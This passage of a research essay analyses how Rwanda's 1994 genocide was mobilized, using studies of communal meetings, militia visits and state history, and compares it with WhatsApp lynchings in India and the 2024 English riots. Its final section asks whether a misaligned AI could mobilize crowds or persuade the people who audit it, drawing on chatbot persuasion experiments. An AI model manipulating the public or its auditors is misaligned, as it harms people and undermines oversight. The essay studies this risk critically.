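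Evidence from after the genocide supports the same reading. Rwanda formally reintroduced umuganda in 2008, and *Dictating Development* uses Saturday rain to study how present-day community meetings affect the uptake of contraception and mosquito nets, which the government was promoting and most people did not want. After the government introduced performance incentives for local leaders, a rainy Saturday reduced the probability of adopting contraception that month by 18 per cent and the probability of getting a net by 10 per cent. Before the incentives, rain made no difference. Meetings apparently changed behaviour only when local leaders had a reason to push for the change.

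### Rain on the way to the village

By April 1994 the organizers could send soldiers and militiamen to a village without waiting for the Saturday communal work meeting. Rogall studied how many residents joined the killing because of these visits.

Across 1,433 villages, which Rogall identifies as sectors, 1 per cent more Category 1 prosecutions went with about 0.63 per cent more Category 2 prosecutions. This correlation alone is weak evidence of causation. Local hatred could have produced both kinds of killer, in which case the correlation would overstate the influence of armed groups. It would understate that influence if the organizers sent most of their men to places where residents were holding back.

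Rogall got around this problem by using road conditions. Soldiers and militiamen mostly travelled by vehicle from Kigali and other towns, along the few good roads. The average village was almost 7 kilometres from one of these roads, along a dirt track that rain turned to mud. A given amount of rain hindered travel more when the track was longer, so Rogall multiplied each village's distance from the main road by the rain that fell along the way during the hundred days of the genocide.

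Remote villages differ from others in wealth, schooling and much else, and so do wet ones. Rogall adjusted for distance and rainfall separately, for rain in the village itself, and for the same multiplication using average rainfall from 1984 to 1993. What remains is whether a remote village's track happened to be unusually wet or dry in the spring of 1994. Rogall's 2015 working paper, which sets out the calculation, uses two equations:

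$$\log M_i = \alpha + \beta\,(\log D_i \times \log R_i) + X'_i\pi + \gamma_p + \varepsilon_i$$

$$\log K_i = \alpha' + \beta'\,\widehat{\log M_i} + X'_i\pi' + \gamma_p + \varepsilon'_i$$

$M_i$ is the number of Category 1 prosecutions in village $i$, which Rogall treats as a count of militiamen and soldiers, and $K_i$ is the number of Category 2 prosecutions. $D_i$ is the distance to the main road, and $R_i$ is the rain along the way. $X_i$ is the set of control variables, $\gamma_p$ is a constant for each prefecture, and $\varepsilon_i$ and $\varepsilon'_i$ are error terms. The first equation predicts how many armed men a village had from how hard it was to reach. The second uses that predicted number, marked with a hat, instead of the actual count to explain civilian participation.

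The estimate of 7.3 civilian participants for each armed man comes from these equations. A one-unit increase in the difficulty of the journey lowered the logarithm of Category 1 prosecutions by 0.509 and the logarithm of Category 2 prosecutions by 0.661. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 1.3, so 1 per cent more armed men led to about 1.3 per cent more civilian participants. The average village had 52 prosecutions in Category 1 and 290 in Category 2. Ten per cent more armed men would therefore be 5.2 men, and 13 per cent more civilians would be about 38 people, or 7.3 for each armed man. The margin of error runs from about 4 to 10.

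From this, Rogall also calculates 13 additional deaths for each armed man, but he assumes that 800,000 people died. With the half a million deaths that most scholars now accept, the same calculation gives about eight.

### What else could have come up the track

Rogall's method assumes that rain on the track affected civilian participation only by keeping armed men away. If rain also kept away killers from other villages, or people carrying news, his estimate would wrongly include their influence in the militia's effect. He argues that few civilians were travelling, because the government had imposed a curfew, men at roadblocks stopped everyone, and less than 1 per cent of people owned a car or truck. His result also holds, and is if anything larger, in communes with no main road, where residents would have needed permission to leave the commune to reach one.

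These are good answers about farmers, but they do not cover officials. Burgomasters and their assistants had vehicles and did not need to worry about a curfew. Mud would have delayed the assistants who drove out to start the killing in Shyanda as much as it delayed a truckload of Interahamwe. Adding a constant for each commune controls for the burgomaster's general attitude and lowers the estimate only from 1.3 to 1.2, but it cannot control for some sectors being harder for him to reach than others. Visiting officials may therefore have mobilized some of the 7.3 recruits attributed to the militias.

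The number of armed men is also uncertain, because Category 1 included people other than visiting militiamen. If a visitor turned a resident into a leader of attacks, both would appear as militiamen in the court records, and each actual visitor would have had a larger effect than Rogall estimates.

Rogall repeated the analysis with rainfall from the same hundred calendar days of every year from 1983 to 2014. Rain in other years should have had no effect, and most of those estimates were close to zero. But rainfall in one other year had a stronger apparent effect on civilian participation than rainfall in 1994 did, and rainfall in two other years had a stronger apparent effect on the number of armed men. The 1994 estimates therefore rank second and third out of 32, which is unusual, though much less so than Rogall's standard errors would suggest.

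For a village at the average distance from a main road, one standard deviation more rain along the track made a mass grave 37 per cent less likely. This evidence comes from outside the courts, so biased witnesses could not have produced the result. Rogall's *Data and Code* (2021) is public, so others can test how much the estimate depends on his choices.

### Teaching, orders or force

In the published article, Rogall says that the armed groups appealed to civilians' obedience. The American Economic Association's summary of his research, *Mobilizing the masses to murder* (2021), goes further and says that the mere presence of these authority figures was enough to mobilize civilians. Rogall had no record of what the men did after they arrived, so he inferred their actions from how civilian participation rose with the number of men.

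Rogall reasoned that if villagers were willing to follow, the first few militiamen to arrive would do most of the teaching and organizing, and each additional man would add less. If villagers fought back, the militiamen would achieve little until there were enough of them to win. Over the whole sample, he found that each additional man added less, as expected if villagers were willing to follow.

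Rogall's main estimate is hard to reconcile with that, because if 1 per cent more armed men brought 1.3 per cent more civilians, then participation grew faster than the number of armed men. But the margin of error is wide enough that participation could have grown more slowly, and he advises caution about the shape of the curve.

Even a reliable curve could not show whether people joined out of obedience or fear. Rogall classifies a village as opposing the militia only if its residents actively resisted, so a man who hated the killing but joined for fear of a fine or a beating looks the same in the data as one who joined because he thought orders should be obeyed. Rogall acknowledges that he cannot tell them apart. The difference matters because many of the prisoners Straus interviewed said they had feared other Hutu.

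Testimony suggests that visiting armed men both taught and pressured people to kill. One killer told Hatzfeld that when men did not know how to kill, Interahamwe showed them which blows to use. Another remembered the visiting Interahamwe shouting at idlers that they had come a long way to help. A foreign witness told Human Rights Watch that soldiers in Kigali were training hesitant young people, and that when the youths would not strike Tutsi, the soldiers stoned the victims until the youths were ready to attack.

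In about 9 per cent of villages, those in communes with the most mixed Hutu and Tutsi households, each additional armed man had a larger effect than the last. Rogall concludes that people there resisted to protect their relatives and that the militia had to force them. His examples are Huye and Ngoma, the commune that included Butare town. But the burgomasters of both communes held out until after Prefect Habyalimana's dismissal, so residents may have resisted partly because officials organized them to. Rogall measured mixed households by commune, so he cannot easily separate the influence of family ties from that of local officials.

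### Did armed groups need the local officials?

In many places officials and armed men worked together, with burgomasters supplying the crowd and soldiers commanding it. Local organizers also asked for armed men when civilians were not enough. Human Rights Watch reproduces a letter of 27 April in which a medical assistant who was helping to lead the killing in Ntyazo told a member of parliament that the Tutsi at Karama had proved stronger than expected. He wanted national police and four more officers to support residents fighting with bows.

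Officials also paid for some of the visits. The prefect of Kibuye emptied the ruling party's youth fund to cover the militia's transport, and Akayesu's commune of Taba spent public money on their food and beer. The interior ministry later set up a fund for such expenses, including petrol and vehicle repairs. When a militiaman arrived in a village, officials might therefore have requested him, fuelled his vehicle and called out the men he was to lead.

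Where officials refused to help, armed groups could override them. National leaders sent militias across commune and prefecture boundaries to intimidate reluctant Hutu, and soldiers directed or allowed militiamen to threaten administrators who dissented.

Rogall's estimate averages over all these situations. He says he has no good measure of the quality of local leaders, so he cannot compare an armed man's effect in villages with willing and reluctant conseillers. If the conseiller usually provided the crowd, an armed man who arrived without his help might have recruited far fewer than seven people. He might also have recruited more, since a village where officials were already organizing the killing had less need of a visitor. The study is good evidence that someone arriving in person made a large difference, but it does not show that armed groups could have managed without the local administration.

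### Would stopping the militias have stopped the genocide?

Rogall believes that about 50,000 soldiers and militiamen were sent out from the towns. Based on 7.3 recruits for each of them, he calculates that they were directly or indirectly responsible for at least 83 per cent of the deaths. He concludes that Dallaire was right to think that 5,000 to 8,000 well-equipped troops could have stopped the genocide. He estimates that stopping the armed groups in Kigali alone would have halved the deaths.

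To reach the figure of 83 per cent, Rogall extrapolates from the effect of small differences in the number of armed men to the removal of most of them. The result depends on his assumption that each man removed would have meant 7.3 fewer recruits. If he had instead used his percentage estimate, in which 1 per cent fewer armed men meant 1.3 per cent fewer civilian participants, the reduction in perpetrators would have been about 73 per cent.

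Rogall's figure of 50,000 men is a bigger problem, because it includes the army, which was fighting the RPF at the same time. Most militia members joined only after the killing had begun, so many of them must have been recruits. Fewer than 50,000 men therefore set out from the towns to mobilize everyone else. This helps Rogall's case for intervention, since a foreign force that arrived in the first days would have faced fewer militiamen than he assumes.

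### Comparing meetings, militias and radio

The three studies examine how Category 2 prosecutions would have changed if one influence had been somewhat stronger or weaker. The table uses a difference of one standard deviation in each influence. The last figure is a rough calculation from Rogall's estimate that a one standard deviation increase in rain reduced the number of armed men by about 30 per cent.

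| Study | Difference between villages | Category 2 prosecutions |
|---|---|---|
| Yanagizawa-Drott | RTLM coverage 22 percentage points higher | 10–11% higher |
| Bonnier and colleagues | About four more rainy Saturdays, 1990–94 | 16–17% lower, as a share of Hutu |
| Rogall | More rain on the track in 1994 | About 40% lower |

Visits by armed men appear to have had the largest effect and RTLM the smallest, but the ranking is only a loose guide. A standard deviation of rainfall is not comparable to one of radio coverage. RTLM also reached few places, so its average effect across the country is a poor measure of its influence on someone who listened every day. The margins of error are wide for all three estimates.

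The effects cannot be added together. A man might have learned at umuganda to answer the conseiller's call, heard on RTLM that the Tutsi were coming to kill him, and joined an attack when a truck of militiamen arrived. If he would have stayed at home had any one of these been missing, his participation belongs in all three estimates. Rogall's 83 per cent and Yanagizawa-Drott's 10 per cent therefore do not mean that other causes account for only 7 per cent.

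Multiplying the estimates does not work either. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 22,400 Category 1 prosecutions to RTLM. If each of those people had recruited 7.3 civilians, the station would have been responsible for another 164,000 Category 2 prosecutions, but his own estimate was 28,000, and the upper end of his range for both categories together was only about 93,000. Either one of the estimates is badly wrong, or the people RTLM drew into Category 1 were much less effective recruiters than the men the organizers sent. The second explanation is plausible because Rogall's figure applies to outsiders who arrived by road, often with guns and government backing, while RTLM's recruits could have been local men who killed with unusual zeal. But it weakens the idea that RTLM worked mainly by inspiring a few hardliners who then mobilized everyone else.

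Rogall also tested whether radio could replace visits by armed men. If the men mainly brought information, they should have affected participation less where more Hutu owned radios, but he found no such difference. He concluded that organizers could not have made up for a shortage of armed men with more propaganda. The margin of error is too large to support that conclusion, and owning a radio in 1991 is a poor measure of hearing RTLM in 1994. He also found no sign that armed men affected participation in neighbouring villages, but the margin of error is again very wide.

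Because the three studies use the same court records, a fault in those records could affect all of them. Rogall and Yanagizawa-Drott checked the records against a household survey and found that where prosecutions were 10 per cent higher, child mortality was 1.7 percentage points higher, a difference of about 8 per cent of the average. The records evidently contain information about where the violence was worst, but this check is less helpful for deciding whether a particular suspect was a militiaman, an official or a farmer.

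### A century of state rule

Officials could mobilize people quickly partly because the Rwandan state was strong. *Problematizing state capacity* treats the genocide as a sign of that strength, since killing so many people in a hundred days takes extensive organization. State strength varied within Rwanda because the precolonial kingdom absorbed some areas much earlier than others.

In *The Origins of Violence in Rwanda*, Heldring (2021) found that villages that had come under central rule a century earlier had twice as much violence in 1994. To check that the state was the cause, he used distance from Nyanza, an early royal capital, to predict when the kingdom reached each place. In an earlier version, *State Capacity and Violence*, he instead used the land's suitability for cattle, because kings had held their territory together through cattle-based patronage. His main conclusion was the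 same.

Before the genocide, when the state was facing rebel attacks, the pattern was reversed, and places with a longer history of central rule had less violence. Heldring concludes that these places followed the government more closely, whether it wanted peace or mass killing. He also ran an experiment with people on either side of a former boundary, and argues that families had passed down norms of obedience.

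This is stronger evidence for obedience than Rogall's, because a habit of following the state can explain both the calm and the violence, while a tradition of hatred or a local shortage of land would explain only the violence. Obedience also fits events in Butare, where most communes stayed fairly quiet until the prefect's dismissal, but it fits less well with Maraba, where residents ignored their conseiller's appeal for calm.

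Heldring's method assumes that being near Nyanza affected the violence only through the history of the state. But Nyanza was the capital of a Tutsi kingdom, and Rogall notes that villages farther away still had smaller Tutsi populations on average. With more potential victims near Nyanza, there could have been more killing there even if people were no more obedient. That would not explain why the same places were calmer before the genocide, but it could explain part of the doubling in 1994.

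## Violence spread by messages without officials: India in 2018 and England in 2024

Rwandans who could hear RTLM also had a conseiller, a burgomaster and often a militia nearby, so the Rwandan studies cannot show how much violence the broadcasts alone would have caused. India and England offer a rough comparison. In both countries false messages reached huge numbers of people, and some of them attacked strangers or minorities without orders from any administrative hierarchy. If officials were essential in Rwanda, the violence in these two countries should have been smaller, shorter or different in kind.

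### Child-kidnapping rumours in India

In 2017 and 2018, WhatsApp messages warned Indians that strangers were kidnapping children, sometimes to steal their organs. Crowds attacked people they took for the kidnappers. The government kept no tally, so journalists compiled their own from news reports. The data outlet IndiaSpend, in figures published by Business Standard, counted 69 attacks between January 2017 and 5 July 2018. Mobs killed 33 people and injured at least 99 in these attacks, and there was no evidence that any of the victims had kidnapped a child.

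Other counts differ because they cover different periods or only fatal attacks. The BBC's *Social media rumours in India* found 31 deaths in 23 incidents over two years. A later count reported by Scroll.in includes 69 attacks in 2018 alone, 94 per cent of them between May and July. All these figures probably miss some attacks in remote places, especially nonfatal ones, but none suggests more than a few dozen deaths.

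In June 2018 Nilotpal Das and Abhijit Nath, two men from Guwahati in the north-eastern state of Assam, stopped at a village to ask for directions. According to the BBC, police said the villagers took them for the kidnappers described in WhatsApp warnings. DW's *Social media fuels mob attacks in India* (2018) reports a more specific rumour, that the two had taken a boy away in a black SUV. A crowd beat both men to death while Das pleaded that he was Assamese. Someone filmed the killing and posted the video, and police arrested more than 40 people.

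The general warning may have made residents suspicious of any stranger, but it could not have alerted them to the arrival of these two men. The rumour about the SUV probably began with someone nearby who had seen the car. That person would have identified a target for the crowd, as RTLM did for the men at a Kigali roadblock when it broadcast a licence plate.

On 1 July villagers in Rainpada, in the western state of Maharashtra, killed five people they suspected of belonging to a kidnapping gang. The killings took place in the village council office before police arrived, according to the Pulitzer Center. Police later arrested a man they said had led the mob, according to a report listed on Scroll.in's *child lifting* page. If the police were right, the crowd had a leader on the spot even though it gathered because of a rumour.

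### Trust in the sender, and older prejudices

Banaji and Bhat did the most detailed research on why people believed and forwarded such messages, published as *WhatsApp Vigilantes*. They held focus groups with WhatsApp users in four large states in 2019 and interviewed experts. Users repeatedly said that who had sent them a message was one of the most important factors in whether they passed it on. They accepted even implausible stories from people they trusted. Some thought it was their civic duty to pass on a warning or to threaten suspicious outsiders, and others wanted to be the first in their area with the news. Rwandans who heard RTLM's broadcasts second-hand also received them from people they knew.

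Banaji and Bhat distinguish the attacks prompted by kidnapping rumours from another kind of mob violence. More than a hundred lynchings had taken place in India since 2015, many of Muslims, Christians, Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste system) and Adivasis (indigenous people), often over claims that the victims had killed or smuggled cows. Vigilantes used WhatsApp to spread lies about their victims, gather support and circulate images of the violence. The people who shared these messages tended to be technologically skilled Hindu men from the upper and middle castes, and they acted mostly out of prejudice and ideology. People who forwarded kidnapping rumours more often did so out of a general mistrust of strangers.

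The two kinds of violence overlapped somewhat, because people mistrusted strangers from some groups more than others. The BBC found that many victims of the kidnapping rumours were foreign visitors or members of ostracized groups. In the eastern state of Odisha, a man named Chhotoray told Scroll.in that police had added to the fear by often blaming unsolved crimes on tribes that the law classed as criminal until 1954. The state's police chief denied this.

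Banaji and Bhat conclude that observers overestimated the role of technology and underestimated that of broadcasters, ministers' speeches and local conditions. WhatsApp funded their research, which calls for some caution, although they also hold the company partly responsible and call for changes to the app. A more important limitation is that they studied how people used WhatsApp, not how particular mobs formed, so their work explains why a rumour was believable better than it explains who called people into the street.

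### From Southport to 27 towns and cities

On 29 July 2024 an attacker killed three girls at a dance event in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, people on social media were giving him a false name and claiming that he was a Muslim asylum seeker. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's parliamentary report *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) describes what followed. Police said the next day that the name was wrong, but the law limited what else they could reveal. X listed the false name among its trending topics, and TikTok suggested it as a search. By 9 August, false or unfounded claims about the attacker had received 155 million impressions on X. That figure counts views rather than people and does not show how many viewers believed the claims.

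The first riot broke out in Southport on 30 July. *Understanding the 2024 Summer Riots in the UK* (Drury, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites about 29 disorderly events in 27 towns and cities over seven days. Rioters attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers, and injured more than 300 police officers. The BBC's *MPs reject two-tier policing claims in 2024 riots* reports a broader count by Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, which found 246 events, 88 of them significant. Not all of these turned violent.

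Drury and colleagues reconstructed the riots in Bristol, Tamworth and Hanley, in Stoke-on-Trent, from videos, posts, arrest records and interviews with police, counter-protesters and witnesses. The dispute in Tamworth began before the Southport murders. The government had started housing asylum seekers in a Holiday Inn Express in 2022, residents had petitioned against it, and the far-right party Britain First had protested there. About a month before the riot, false stories about harassment by asylum seekers led people to form a Facebook group that wanted to "get illegal migrants out of our town".

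On 3 August a digital flyer appeared in the group, advertising a peaceful protest at the hotel at 7 p.m. the next day. About 250 people came. About half charged the police, and some later broke open a fire door and started a fire inside. Meanwhile, the hotel's security team moved residents to higher floors. About 50 officers held out for more than two hours until reinforcements arrived. No residents were injured.

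*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) argues that unrest usually needs long-standing tension as well as a trigger, and the sequence fits that argument. The claims about Southport reached people across the country, so they alone cannot explain why Tamworth had a riot and most other towns did not. Poverty does not fully explain this either, since Drury and colleagues note that many deprived areas had no riot.

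In Hanley, a false message changed the course of a riot already under way. After a clash outside a mosque on 3 August, far-right figures shared videos of two injured men and claimed that both had been stabbed and one had died. When the claim reached the anti-immigrant crowd at the town hall at 13:45, its members left together, and 200 to 250 people soon converged on a different mosque. Police publicly denied the stabbings at 17:15. Drury and colleagues think the denial helped stop more people from coming, but the crowd had already begun to shrink.

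### Who organized the English riots

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that online activity "played a key part" in driving the violence, and that platforms had amplified harmful posts, some made with generative AI. It also heard that people had coordinated the unrest in closed Telegram and WhatsApp groups. Its evidence on reach is strong, but it did not compare places or people with more and less exposure, so it could not estimate how many rioters would have stayed at home without the online activity.

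HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, put less weight on organization. In *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, it reported no conclusive evidence that any specific group or network had planned and coordinated the disorder. It found that disaffected individuals, influencers and groups had incited people, and that most participants lived locally. The speed and volume of online content helped the disorder spread.

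Drury and colleagues found more planning, at least locally. Far-right activists helped plan and promote the events in Hanley and Bristol, and football supporters whom police already considered a risk came in groups to all three riots. In Hanley, rival groups of Stoke City and Port Vale fans appeared to have set aside their feud to take part. These findings are compatible with the inspectorate's, since a riot can have local organizers without a national network.

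The two investigations are harder to reconcile on motive. HMICFRS said that the disorder was mainly unrelated to ideology or political views, but the crowds that Drury and colleagues studied all targeted asylum seekers' hotels or mosques. People who only wanted to fight the police had no need to choose those targets. Neither investigation is a good guide to what individual rioters were thinking, because the inspectorate interviewed people in the police service and Drury and colleagues could not persuade any rioters to talk.

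The Children's Commissioner for England interviewed children who faced charges, 17 of them according to Drury and colleagues, and found that curiosity, distrust of the police and a lack of opportunities had motivated them more than racism or misinformation. Like the prisoners Straus met in Rwanda, these children had a reason to choose the less damaging explanation, and they may not have been typical of the adults.

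### Arrests, sentences and the end of the riots

By May 2025 police had made 1,840 arrests over the 2024 disorder and prosecutors had charged 1,103 people, according to *Policing Took Action* (2025), a statement by the National Police Chiefs' Council. The head of the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, said that swift and significant sentences had "undoubtedly" deterred people. The Home Office's *Home Secretary statement on disorder* likewise credited the response of the government and the courts.

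Deterrence is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly timing. The wave lasted a week, so most sentences must have been passed after it ended. Those sentences could have prevented a second wave, but the arrests and the police in the streets are more likely to have helped end the first. Large counter-demonstrations across the country on 7 August may also have discouraged people by showing them how many others disagreed, but the last riots that Drury and colleagues list took place on 5 August. They consider it an open question how the wave ended.

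### The comparison with Rwanda

| | Rwanda, 1994 | India, 2017–18 | England, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People taking part | 175,000–210,000 attackers, on Straus's estimate | Unknown; 69 attacks in 18 months | 200–400 at each of three riots, out of about 29 |
| Duration | About 100 days | Separate attacks, most of them in May–July 2018 | Seven days |
| Who assembled people | Officials, party leaders, militias and neighbours | Neighbours and people who passed on rumours | Far-right activists, online groups and football supporters |
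| Who punished refusal | Officials, militias and other residents | Nobody, as far as is known | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Did the state stop it? | No, the government organized it and the RPF ended it | Police made arrests, often after the killing | Police contained the riots, and courts jailed rioters |

A far smaller share of the population took part in the violence in England than in Rwanda. If all 29 English riots had been as large as the one in Hanley, and half of each crowd had joined in the disorder, about 6,000 people would have taken part, or one in every 10,000 people in England. On Straus's lower estimate, about one Rwandan in 40 belonged to a group that killed or tried to. The English figure is a rough guess, but even if the true number were several times higher, the share would still be far below Rwanda's. India's share would be smaller still than England's.

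Messages kept producing new crowds in new places, but there is little sign that they could keep the same people attacking others for weeks. Most of the Indian attacks fell within three months, about as long as the genocide lasted, but each crowd formed around particular strangers and had nothing more to do once it had attacked them. The riots in Bristol, Hanley and Tamworth each lasted five to seven hours. During the genocide, by contrast, the groups in Maraba met almost every morning to hunt for people in hiding.

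People did assemble others in India and England, so the violence did not spread through messages alone in either case. But these organizers could not compel anyone to come. People could ignore the flyer in Tamworth, which gave a time and a place, whereas a Rwandan who ignored the conseiller could expect a visit, and perhaps a fine or the loss of his property.

Refusing to join was also safe enough that some people openly opposed the violence. In Bristol, about 200 anti-immigrant participants faced 600 to 700 counter-protesters, some of whom linked arms to protect the entrance of a hotel. In Tamworth, about half the crowd only watched, although their cheers may have encouraged the others. Banaji and Bhat describe an even milder pressure in India, where respect for the person who had sent a false message often kept users from reporting it.

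### What two cases cannot settle

The small scale of the violence in India and England fits the view that local officials were essential in Rwanda, but it also fits the view that officials hardly mattered and the attitude of the state mattered a great deal. English rioters risked prison, while RTLM told its listeners that nobody would punish them for killing Tutsi. Police in England could get between a crowd and its target, whereas the organizers in Rwanda had soldiers who could direct the attack.

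India separates the two explanations slightly better because the police in Rainpada arrived too late to protect anyone, and the killing still stopped at five people. But the attackers there could expect arrests afterwards, and the Lowy Institute reports that India's Supreme Court condemned the lynchings that month. Some parts of the Indian state were less hostile to vigilantes than others. In a case of violence against the family of a Muslim man named Akhlaq, Human Rights Watch found that senior politicians of the Bharatiya Janata Party, India's ruling party, had backed the suspects' alleged actions. More than three years later, the trial had not begun.

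Rwanda was also at war, so a warning about infiltrators was believable in a way that a rumour about kidnappers or asylum seekers was not. Many Rwandans had to overcome years of acquaintance to kill their neighbours, while a crowd that attacks a passing stranger does not.

Choosing India and England as cases probably makes messages look more powerful than they usually are, because both attracted attention only after people had acted on what they read. Most false rumours lead to no violence. A better test would be a country whose government wanted a minority dead and broadcast appeals to kill, but had nobody in the villages to organize the killing. Rwanda in 1994 does not provide that test, because it had a responsable in nearly every cell.

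## Could an AI do the work of local officials?

The crowds in India and England formed without orders from any administration, and an AI trying to mobilize large numbers of people would also have no administration behind it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could use persuasion to influence important decisions, including the judgments of the people who audit it. Mass mobilization would be much harder because the AI would need thousands of people to do something dangerous, plainly wrong or against their own interests, and it would have no officials, police or militia to send to the homes of those who refused.

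RTLM could reach many people at once but could not reply to them. A chatbot can reach many people and reply to each, which makes it more like the recruiters who came to people's doors. But the prisoners Straus interviewed remembered recruiters who did not rely on conversation alone and had the backing of officials, armed men or other neighbours.

### What local authorities supplied

In the Rwandan cases, six things seem to have helped organizers turn out large numbers of men day after day. For each one, the table gives an example of how officials supplied it and of who supplied it when officials did not.

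| Function | Officials | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| A recognized right to give orders | People in the south regarded the burgomaster as a legitimate authority | A party leader and former soldier in Maraba |
| Power to assemble people | Officials summoned residents with whistles and drums | A butcher in Shyanda told men to meet at a bar |
| Knowledge of who lived where | Burgomasters kept the population register | Neighbours, and sometimes RTLM's announcers |
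| A watch on who stayed away | Conseillers signed men up house by house and posted rotas | Neighbours and local organizers |
| Punishment for refusal | Burgomasters ordered or allowed people to burn the houses of men who refused | Militias and local organizers, who imposed fines |
| A promise of impunity | Burgomasters gave permission for the killing | National leaders and RTLM's announcers |

The butcher and the former soldier show that a man could do much of this without holding state office. But both lived among the men they led, and both organized killing openly only after the government had made clear that it would not stop them.

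### Changing people's opinions

Researchers have tested AI more thoroughly on persuasion than on any other part of an official's work. In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot for about ten minutes and rate the statement again. The researchers compare them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on 707 issues with 76,977 UK adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. The strongest models moved the average answer by about 9 to 12 points. Talking with an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, so the ability to reply evidently mattered. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, one of the models, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

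Giving the AI information about the person it was talking to increased opinion change by less than half a point on average. A responsable's knowledge of his residents would therefore have done little to help these chatbots change opinions. Rwandan officials used such knowledge mainly to find people rather than to persuade them.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election in the United States, Canada or Poland. The effects on candidate preference were larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the effects might not be the same in a real campaign (Nature Asia,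 2025).

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closer to a comparison with human recruiters, because it tested AI against ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved opinions by 13 or 14 points, the debaters by about 8 and the canvassers by about 7. Among people who had opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with humans, depending on the group.

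The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and contained many more factual claims. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, debaters with extra coaching did equally well. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

These conversations all took place in text, which put the canvassers at a disadvantage because they usually work face to face. The study is therefore strong evidence that a chatbot can outperform a skilled recruiter in writing, but it cannot show that a chatbot would outperform one who visits in person.

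The effects also faded. At follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Rwanda's organizers had to keep men coming back for up to a hundred days, though they could send someone to see them again each morning. An AI could also talk to the same person every day, but these experiments did not test the effect of months of daily conversation.

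Warnings also weaken the effect. In two American experiments with 1,992 and 1,216 participants, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning cut the AI's effect by about 46 per cent. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people in the UK that a chatbot intended to persuade them also made it less persuasive. Earlier research had found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. People seem to be more wary of attempts to influence them than of machines. A misaligned AI would have no reason to announce its intentions, so the warning would have to come from someone else.

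### From an opinion to a costly act

Many Rwandans who saw Tutsi as the enemy never attacked anyone, so an effect on opinion is a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour directly. In the study, AI models talked to 14,779 adults in the UK about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants could then sign the petition with their name and email address. The table combines these results with those of the contest between AI and canvassers, in which the two also competed to raise money for the charity Save the Children.

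| What people could do | Effect of talking with an AI |
|---|---|
| Sign a real petition, first experiment | 12.8 percentage points more people signed |
| Sign a real petition, second experiment | 19.7 percentage points more people signed |
| Give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children | 21 pence more on average |
| Click a screen up to 100 times to raise money | 2.3 more clicks on average |

Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, the AI increased donations to Save the Children about three times as much as the canvassers did. But the researchers could no longer detect the AI's effect on giving when they offered people a new chance to donate four and a half months later. The result was weakest for the clicking task, which was the most tedious, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers left out one petition, on child poverty.

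In the petition study, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had been unconvinced, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathized with the cause. Eight different conversation styles each raised signing by 16 to 24 points. The researchers suspect that getting people to engage at all may be harder than finding the right argument.

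The result about sympathizers makes the comparison with Rwanda more worrying in one respect. The war and years of propaganda had already done much to convince people there that the Tutsi were the enemy, so organizers mainly needed to get men who believed it out of their houses. An AI that is good at prompting sympathizers to act would do a similar job.

But signing a petition is legal, respectable and takes a minute. The participants were paid for their time, and nobody would have thought worse of them for signing. Joining an attack is too different for us to extrapolate from these results, and no ethical experiment could measure whether a conversation would get someone to do it. If how much an act demands of people matters as much as the clicking task suggests, a conversation with a 20-point effect on signatures could have almost no effect on violence.

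### Would people take orders from an AI?

An official did not always have to persuade anyone, because people thought he had a right to tell them what to do. Experiments have had mixed results on whether people grant machines the same right.

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans a pile of 20 coins that shrank by one every second. Participants could press a button at any time and keep what was left, at ten cents a coin. The rule was to wait for a signal, which cost them $1.20, but there was no penalty for breaking it. Some participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and others that another person had. About 64 per cent of each group obeyed.

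In the experiment, people were more likely to obey a rule if they thought that others obeyed it and disapproved of those who did not. These expectations had a stronger effect on people who felt close to whoever had set the rule, whether a person or ChatGPT. However, the rule was to wait for a signal, which is pointless but harms nobody, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether people would obey a harmful rule.

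People seem less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI than from a human. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) consistently found this in four experiments with 1,701 participants. One reason was that people saw the AI as having less of a mind. *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) found that people also followed moral advice less when it came from an AI, because they worried less about what it would think of them. Much of the pressure in Rwanda came from being seen to refuse, and an AI apparently exerts less of that pressure. The 2023 paper was published only months after the release of ChatGPT, though, and people may have become more used to taking instructions from AI since then.

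Robots have also produced mixed results. Konrad Maj and colleagues asked people to change the extensions of computer files, a very dull job, under the supervision of either a humanoid robot or a human. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* reports that 63 per cent obeyed the robot and 75 per cent obeyed the human. People supervised by the robot also took more than three times as long on each file.

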